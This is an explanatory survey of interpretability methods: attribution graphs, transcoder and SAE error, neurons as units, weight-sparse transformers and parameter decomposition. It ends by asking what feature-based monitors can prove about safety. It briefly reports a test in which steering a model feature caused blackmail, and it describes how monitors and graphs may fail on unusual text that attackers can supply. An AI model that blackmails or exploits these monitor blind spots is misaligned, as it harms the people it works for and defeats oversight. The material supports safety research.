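|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 55 nodes in reasonable time, but about 30% of the weighted input to them is then unexplained.

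Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Haiku, estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement by people who know the tool well. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

A graph can also contain readable features without showing why the model gave its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked Haiku what single question it would ask him. Haiku chose to ask about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and both supported the answer. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish these conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph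 whether the model had chosen the question for that reason.

### Activity that no feature accounts for

In the worst cases, error nodes hide almost all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a macro that searches files for passwords, in a request with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

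The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for SAEs, where inputs unlike the training data need more features to describe them and often have a larger reconstruction error. Attempts to bypass a model's safeguards often use unusual text, so graphs may be least complete in some of the cases where safety researchers most need them.

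Missing features also make it hard to interpret a negative result. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for words that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", can be active before it starts that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or it may have planned a word that the transcoder has no feature for.

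Larger dictionaries may recover some of the activity that an SAE misses but leave a remainder that needs a different explanation, because the errors seem to consist only partly of features that training has not yet found. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it cannot. The researchers trained a new SAE on each part, and the one trained on the nonlinear part rebuilt its data less well and learned less interpretable features. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features.

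*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study, looked at what the errors do in Gemma-2-2B. The model had to choose a verb in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The researchers kept the features and errors with the largest estimated effects and replaced everything else with its average value. They scored the result as

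faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything averaged) / (score of the full model − score with everything averaged)

where the score is the model's preference for the correct verb. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 2 and the averaged model 0, faithfulness is 0.5. If the full model scores only 0.1, the same circuit gets a faithfulness of 20, so prompts on which the model was unsure can distort the average.

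After the researchers removed the uncertain prompts, the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others. Removing the errors in the residual stream did much more damage than removing those in MLP and attention outputs. The researchers speculate that the residual errors contain intermediate stages of features that the model builds over several layers, which an SAE at one layer would not detect. They do not all agree on this explanation.

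### The loss from inserting an SAE

Error nodes let a graph match the model's answer exactly, but they do so by adding back what the dictionary missed. Without that correction, the model's predictions get worse, and researchers often report by how much as the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with the activation deleted − original loss)

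Suppose the original loss is 2, inserting the SAE raises it to 2.5, and deleting the activation raises it to 12. The score is 1 − 0.5/10 = 95%. Even a poor reconstruction gets a high score, because it is compared with deleting the whole activation, which ruins the model.

An SAE's errors look more serious when measured in training compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a 2024 result that GPT-4, with a TopK SAE inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The equivalent cut in compute is large partly because predictions improve slowly as compute grows. If the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a tenth of the compute raises that part by a factor of 10⁰·⁰⁵, or about 1.12, so an SAE that raised it by 12% would do as much harm as cutting training compute by 90%.

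This means that the missing part affects predictions in ways that took a lot of training to achieve, not that the features describe only 10% of what the model knows.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the loss with little compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reduced it significantly by adding a brief final training stage in which the SAE also learns to preserve the model's predictions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* instead fine-tunes the language model to fit the SAE. The adapted model works better with the SAE, but it differs slightly from the model that researchers set out to explain.

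Replacing all the MLPs at once is harder, because errors in early layers affect everything after them. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for the company's best cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small. This is similar to the result for the 18-layer model, although the two groups used different models and texts.

### Features that matter because they are off

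A graph normally includes only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that another feature has switched off. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. He is not a known athlete, and the model replied that it could find no record of him. They used the graph to trace this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a person and an assistant activate this group by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

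When the question was about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, which were weak or completely off. An ordinary graph of this answer could show why the model chose basketball over other sports, but it would leave out much of why the model answered at all.

The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the two prompts, then added them to the graph. When they strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Unexpectedly, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. Most interesting effects also required interventions much stronger than the features' natural strengths, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

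Comparing prompts works when researchers already suspect what to compare. Otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking first for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five pairs of public TopK sparse autoencoders for small Pythia models. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and weakening it by 10% did so in 19% to 25%.

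A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, so a small change in one score can change which features are active. Suppose it keeps two, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. Removing an earlier feature raises the third score by just 0.2, to 3.2. The third feature then replaces the second, so its strength rises from 0 to 3.2 and the second feature's strength falls from 3.1 to 0. A graph that keeps the original set of active features would predict no change in the third feature. In the cases where the set changed, features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in strengths.

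Li proposes predicting the new scores of all features, including inactive ones, and then reselecting the active ones. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted changes from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But when Li used the predicted strengths to estimate the effect on the model's choice of verb, reselecting made the estimate worse. The features that entered and left implied a larger change in the activation than the model made. Some of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE's selection rule rather than from the model's computation.

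The problem also depends on the type of dictionary. In an SAE with a plain ReLU, feature strengths rise smoothly from zero, and the features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

### Answers that attention decides

Because attention is frozen in the graph, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text over another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. In the graph, a feature for text that follows "(B)" was active on the correct option and led to the answer "B". This is accurate, but it does not explain how the model knew that 1945 was right, because the model's choice depended on which option it attended to.

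The researchers then found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions confirmed that these features were important, but exactly how they guided attention remained unclear, and the researchers had to piece together a hypothesis by hand. They suspect that attention plays a similar role in many kinds of prompts. Later work by Kamath and colleagues on pairs of features in attention partly fills this gap, but it adds many more interactions to examine.

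### Testing whether the original model works the same way

A graph describes the corrected replacement model, which could produce the same answer as the original model by different steps. Researchers call a graph mechanistically faithful if its steps match those of the original model. They test this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects.

Individual connections in these graphs are fairly accurate. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on other features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

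One layer after a disturbance, the full set of changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since for changes of equal length a cosine of 0.8 gives a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Over further layers the changes diverged, more in size than in direction. Larger dictionaries did not solve this divergence and were slightly worse in some tests.

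The corrections do not adjust to an intervention. In the earlier example, the error node adds 2 because the features rebuilt 8 out of 10. If an intervention changed the MLP's output to 6 and the features then rebuilt 5, the right correction would be 1, but the graph would still add 2. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors are another reason the sizes are wrong.

The researchers' successful interventions are compatible with these results because those tests were less demanding. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the one with the strongest effect, and mainly checked whether other features became stronger or weaker. They often had to push features well below zero to change an answer. These tests support the broad outline of a graph, such as the two parallel paths in addition, more than its individual numbers.

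Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small prefers numbers above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year. The graph led to features that fire before larger numbers in ordinary text, but the most influential one promoted much the same years whatever the starting year was. For example, it promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. The features were relevant, but they divided up the task differently from the neurons. Goodfire notes that measuring each feature in isolation may have hidden how they work together.

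### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without copying its mechanism. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When the training inputs were random, the transcoder learned these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. Even when this input made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that detected it and produced the whole output at once. The layer doesn't treat this input as a special case, but the transcoder learned to do so because its sparsity penalty is lower when it uses one feature on this input instead of three.

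The real layer and the transcoder's new feature both output (1, 1, 1) on the repeated input, but they respond differently to a small change. Suppose the feature's strength is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, and it writes that amount to all three places. If the first number falls to 0.9, the real layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), while the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A researcher studying the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the three numbers affect one another.

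Olah removed the memorising feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The remaining features were still slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match these responses exactly, because superposition also affects them.

A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent the steps of a computation, because its features can write directly to later layers. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this with a small network whose mechanism the researchers had set by hand. The network takes two pairs of true-or-false inputs and computes whether exactly one input in each pair is true. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The trained transcoder reproduced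 both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on these features would show the network's two steps as one.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In the design that Ameisen and colleagues used, the penalty depends on a feature's strength and on the combined length of all its decoder directions. Suppose every strength is 1 and every decoder direction has length 1. Leaving aside the curve that the penalty applies to large values, two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while one feature that writes to both layers has a penalty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The single feature has the lower penalty even when the original model computes the second result from the first.

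Every combination is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs, but a language model's computations may be much harder to replace in this way. The evidence from real models is preliminary. When Gemma-2-2B completed the text of a common software licence, separate transcoders for each layer pointed to general features for lists of verbs alongside some memorisation, while a cross-layer transcoder pointed to memorisation alone. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so either account could be right.

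The higher replacement score of cross-layer transcoders is hard to interpret because shorter paths pass through fewer error nodes. This raises the score whether the model takes fewer steps or the transcoder has skipped some of them. Comparing the two kinds of graph on the same prompt can show where they disagree, but researchers then need to intervene on those steps in the original model to find out whether it uses them.

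## Neurons, weights and parameters as alternative units

Some of the difficulties described so far, including absorption, error nodes and features that change with the random seed, arise because researchers train a second network, the dictionary, to describe the language model. Dividing the model differently might avoid these problems and leave fewer interactions to explain. The main alternatives are to use the model's own neurons, to train models with few connections, or to split up the weights instead of the activations.

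### The case that researchers misread superposition

Researchers gave up on neurons largely because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they had misread the evidence. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped find some of the best-known examples of such neurons.

He went back to InceptionV1, the early image-recognition network that supplied many of them. When he first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He has since trained versions of the same size on the same data, with newer design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. The smaller networks had broader neurons, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network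 had several. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, the smaller networks should have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

Cammarata also reinterprets the famous examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape common to both. In another example, a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. Under superposition, later neurons should use that combination to recover the car, but Cammarata says that none do.

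He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect others derived from it during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This history explains why the neuron fires on all three and makes the mixture much less arbitrary. But someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" still wouldn't predict that it fires on "do it yourself".

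A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways this can happen, including when features are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, but each neuron responds to both.

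Superposition could also exist in one part of a model and not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, individual neurons could be understandable while the virtual weights between them are still misleading, because those weights pass through the residual stream, where features are in superposition.

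### One job per pole

In many recent models, a neuron's output can be negative as well as positive. The neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth function:

a = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the gate is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86. With an up value of 2, the neuron outputs about 5.7 and adds that multiple of its fixed pattern to the residual stream. With an up value of −2, it subtracts the same amount. The two signs (poles) can therefore have different triggers and opposite effects, so Cammarata counts them separately.

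Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier figures were far lower. The median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

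Better tools and newer models may explain much of this change, but the question is also different. Under Cammarata's count, a pole can have one main job even if it also activates weakly on related things. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing, and he warns against treating them as precise. To meet the strict definition of a recognisable meaning, a description would also have to predict when each pole fires.

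### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), tests prediction directly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

To test how many neurons matter on one token, the group set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every forward pass. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of the effect on ordinary predictions therefore comes from a small share of strong activations, and describing those may be enough for many purposes.

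A 2.9% rise in loss may still hide a drop in ability. If we again assume that the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a 2.9% rise in that part would do as much harm as cutting training compute by 44%, since 1.029⁻²⁰ is about 0.56. That is far less harm than in the early result for GPT-4 with an SAE inserted, but the weak activations do contain something useful.

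To find out what neurons do, researchers traced which components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then sorted the neuron's activations into modes according to these connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The method uses evidence about a neuron's downstream effects, which ordinary feature labels leave out, so part of its success may come from better descriptions rather than better units.

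AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text makes the test fairly easy, since even a vague description can pass. The same accuracy would also produce many false positives for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires on 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds, then among 10,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would fire on only 16% of the flagged passages.

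Simulation is a harder test, because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The group removed a neuron, replaced its activations with the predicted ones and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. Suppose removal raises the loss by 0.10, and the best achievable replacement would reverse 0.08 of that. Reversing 0.058 would then give a score of 73%, the result the group reports. The test covers only the ranges where neurons fire strongly, so it supports the descriptions where they matter most but does not show whether they hold for weak activations.

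The group also used the descriptions to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture a real trigger, since the agents had to go beyond the examples. However, a description may still omit other triggers.

Goodfire sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in models being readable. Results from other groups therefore matter a good deal here.

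### Evidence from outside Goodfire

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on matching a verb to its subject. They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average values.

Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons' contributions back into the residual stream. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly.

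The paper also repeats the experiment on the task of finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. Because neurons are part of the model, these circuits don't need error nodes to account for an imperfect reconstruction of the MLP. However, the attribution method also freezes attention, so it has the same difficulty explaining why the model attended to one token over another.

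In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to relate neurons in different parts of the model.

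One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". Labels can therefore fail for neurons as they do for features, by describing the inputs that activate a unit but not its effect on the output.

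Facts still involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, although the neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. Each neuron may be understandable on its own, but a person would have to combine many of them to explain the model's answer.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their triggers and outputs, without training anything. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

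Neurons did worse in a 2025 comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, who set neurons' weak activations to zero and found that transcoder features were better interpretable replacements for the MLPs than the remaining activations. This doesn't directly contradict the 2026 results, because a neuron can be useful in a small circuit for verb agreement without being the best unit for summarising everything an MLP does. The choice of unit may also depend on whether researchers want to interpret the units themselves or the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that weights between features are generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons, although many of the weights between features remain useful and would need explaining.

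### How many neurons a model needs at once

The most direct challenge to Goodfire's sparsity result is about absolute numbers rather than percentages. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and found, for each model, the smallest share of neurons that kept the loss within 2.9% of the original.

Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold. The same happened, to different degrees, in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token:

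| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 286,000 neurons active on one token form about 41 billion pairs that could interact, while the 235 active features in the largest Haiku transcoder form 27,495. The comparison favours the transcoder because it leaves out more of the model's activity, but using neurons as units clearly does not by itself reduce the number of possible interactions. It does so for a particular behaviour if a few hundred neurons are enough to explain it, as they were for verb agreement.

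The figures for Goodfire's own model also depend on what researchers count. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left an always-on shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai counted the shared expert as well and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the required share to 12%.

The router may also account for some of the apparent clarity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when the tokens were grouped by a standard clustering method instead. Neurons in an expert that receives mostly similar tokens have fewer chances to respond to something unrelated. The study did not include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token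 is.

### Whether the results extend to unusual text

Another reply concerns the texts on which Goodfire tested the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. An explanation that works on familiar text may add little to what a person could learn by reading the prompt.

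The post proposes testing neurons on random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These are sensible tests of the sparsity result in particular, because removing weak activations may be harmless on average, but unusual text could depend on them more. Neurons have an advantage on such text because the model computes with the same neurons on every input, whereas an SAE may lack features for text unlike its training data, though the neurons' descriptions could still fail.

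Several researchers think Cammarata's essay overstates what has changed. According to reporting quoted in *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far. He also accepts that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter, which is the main difficulty with features too.

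### Models trained with few connections

Researchers can also try to train models to have fewer interactions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to zero. A neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few places in the residual stream. If neuron A writes to places 3 and 17, and neuron B reads from places 5 and 40, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. In an ordinary model, both neurons use the whole stream, so they almost always have some connection, even if it serves no purpose.

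The group compared sparse and ordinary models with similar loss on simple tasks. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it, and the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the model needed those parts.

One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the matching quotation mark. In the circuit that does this, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. A person can follow every step of this circuit, which is rarely possible in an attribution graph with hundreds of features.

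A neuron with sparse connections can still have more than one meaning. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows a neuron from OpenAI's Python model whose strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for" and whose strongest negative activations are on the function "sorted". Lin, Chanin and Hanna display and label the positive and negative activations separately, and Cammarata also recommends counting them separately.

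Researchers have also tried to interpret single weights. Lin and colleagues describe a project that removes one weight at a time and measures how much the model's predictions change on many samples. The aim is to write a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters, which is a much stricter standard than a plausible label. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were individually interpretable, far more than in ordinary models, and the zero weights need no explanation. A single weight can still take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each, so its role still depends partly on context.

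A small circuit may also misrepresent how the full model works. Jacob Drori, who replicated the method in 2026, reported evidence that its circuits can be unfaithful. Pruning keeps the parts that do the task well once the others are removed, and these may not be the parts that did the task in the full model. Suppose four parts of a model add 3, −2, 1 and −1 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 1. The third part alone also gives 1, so pruning could keep it and discard the rest. Removing it from the full model lowers the score to 0, so it also looks necessary. But a description of that part would leave out the largest contribution, 3, and the −2 that offsets most of it.

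The bigger limitation is that the models people use are not sparse. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that convert between their activations. The training aims to keep predictions accurate when a computation passes through a mix of sparse and ordinary layers. Researchers could then test an explanation of the sparse model on the ordinary one, but they would still have to show that the two models use the same steps.

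Sparsely connected transcoders apply the same idea without changing the language model. In a preliminary study in 2025, Drori trained cross-layer transcoders in which each feature could depend on only a few earlier features. Many of the features and connections looked interpretable, and allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error. A researcher can therefore choose to have fewer interactions by accepting a less accurate description. These transcoders still have the usual problems of a trained replacement. For example, they may reach the right output through steps the language model doesn't use.

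### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights, which determine the computation on every prompt. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. An early version from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered on each input. These estimates can be wrong when a piece's effect is nonlinear. The method also needed a lot of compute because every piece was as large as the whole network.

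*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₖvₖᵀ

Each subcomponent reads how far its input points along v and writes that amount along u. Like a transcoder feature, it reads from one direction and writes to another, but it has no threshold of its own, and the model keeps its existing nonlinear functions.

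To decide which subcomponents matter on an input, the method trains a small network to give each one an importance g between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training makes the importances as low as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same.

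Multiplying subcomponents by random amounts, instead of simply removing them, keeps the method from overlooking ones that cancel out. Suppose two subcomponents contribute 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant. Multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.1 changes their total contribution from 0 to 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so the method has to count both as used by the model.

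When many subcomponents each contribute a little, removing random amounts of them can fail to show that they matter. If 50 subcomponents each contribute 0.1 and another 50 each contribute −0.1, removing a random amount of each typically changes the total by only about 0.3, because the errors mostly cancel. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones changes it by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, which looks for such damaging choices and so tests more strictly whether the supposedly unimportant subcomponents really are unimportant. The method also keeps any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights as a separate component, so the decomposition always adds up to the original weights.

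The paper applied the method to a language model and found that the subcomponents were highly interpretable. In attention layers, a subcomponent typically spanned several heads, which suggests that heads are not the natural units of attention. The decomposition also made some interactions between queries and keys specific enough to study, such as those between one query subcomponent and two key subcomponents. The researchers then edited the model's weights by hand to change how it performed a computation. This tests an explanation more directly than finding texts that fit a label.

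Linsefors points out that the decomposition found fewer active MLP subcomponents than the model has neurons. If the MLPs contained many more separate mechanisms than neurons, a successful decomposition should have found more. A method that rewards using few pieces could also merge or miss rare mechanisms, so the count doesn't establish whether MLPs use superposition. But it is much smaller than the millions of features in a large dictionary, which supports the view that some of the dictionary's apparent complexity comes from splitting activations.

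Having fewer subcomponents does not make their effects additive, because they still feed into the model's nonlinear functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines nonlinear interactions between subcomponents, as well as pairs of them in attention. Researchers also group subcomponents that work together into larger components, so the function of one subcomponent may be unclear without the others, even though it comes directly from the weights.

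## What features can establish about a whole model

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the whole model, not just about one of its answers. They may claim that the model contains a certain mechanism, that it lacks one, or that it will behave a certain way on new inputs. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

### Presence, absence and prediction

The presence of a mechanism is the easiest thing to establish about a whole model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit, Ameisen and colleagues found a lookup feature for 6 + 9, and when they inhibited it, the model no longer got the answer's last digit right. One well-tested case like this is enough to conclude that the model has such a mechanism and uses it on that prompt. The conclusion holds even if the dictionary misses a lot of other activity and most of its labels are poor. The main risk is that a strong intervention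 puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, so results at natural strengths are more convincing.

An attribution graph that shows no mechanism for carrying the 1, as people learn to do in school, is weak evidence that Haiku lacks such a mechanism. The mechanism could be hidden in an error node, in how attention chooses tokens, or in a feature with the wrong label. It could also be spread over several features or appear only on longer sums. To show that Haiku lacks the mechanism, researchers would need a complete dictionary, correct labels and knowledge of how the features interact.

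Stronger predictions about a model are harder to make. Testing a sample of sums is enough to predict that Haiku will usually add two-digit numbers correctly, without looking inside the model. Knowing the mechanism helps when the new inputs look different, such as a table of measurements that requires addition. But predicting that Haiku will never make a mistake means ruling out every mechanism that could interfere. Many of the safety assurances people want are also claims that a model lacks some mechanism.

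### If no harmful feature is active

A tempting safety argument is that researchers can find the features for deception, manipulation and other harmful behaviour, check that none of them is active, and conclude that the model is safe. The argument relies on several premises:

1. The dictionary has a feature for every harmful plan the model can represent.
2. Researchers know which features these are.
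3. Each of these features fires whenever the plan is present.
4. Features that look harmless do not cause harm in combination.
5. The model cannot cause harm without representing a harmful plan.
6. Results on the tested prompts also hold for the prompts the model will receive in use.

No current feature dictionary is known to be complete. For example, error nodes hid how Haiku recognised the scrambled password request as harmful. Researchers also have no list of every harmful plan a model could represent, so they can't check whether a dictionary covers them all.

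It is also hard to tell which features are harmful. In Anthropic's 2026 blackmail test, several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one caused blackmail when strengthened. Tian and colleagues measured features' sensitivity and found that even a correctly labelled feature may not fire on every text that fits its label.

The premise about combinations fails in ordinary cases. An email that tricks someone into revealing a password might activate features for banks, polite requests and urgency, all of which honest emails can also activate. A model can also cause harm without a harmful plan, for example by stating the wrong dose of a medicine because it learned false information.

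Researchers who test a model once and then release it have to assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. If they monitor every response instead, they don't need this assumption, but the monitor may fail on unusual text, which attackers can supply deliberately.

Monitoring can still be useful despite these problems. Suppose the premises about completeness, labels and firing each hold for 90% of harmful plans, independently. A monitor would then detect 0.9³, or about 73%, of the plans. If 1% of responses involve a harmful plan and the monitor raises no false alarms, a response without an alarm has about a 0.27% chance of involving one. This reduction in risk is useful but far from proof of safety. The real reduction could be much smaller because the failures may not be independent. For example, a dictionary's labels are likely to be wrong on text that it represents badly.

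### Features against a simple probe

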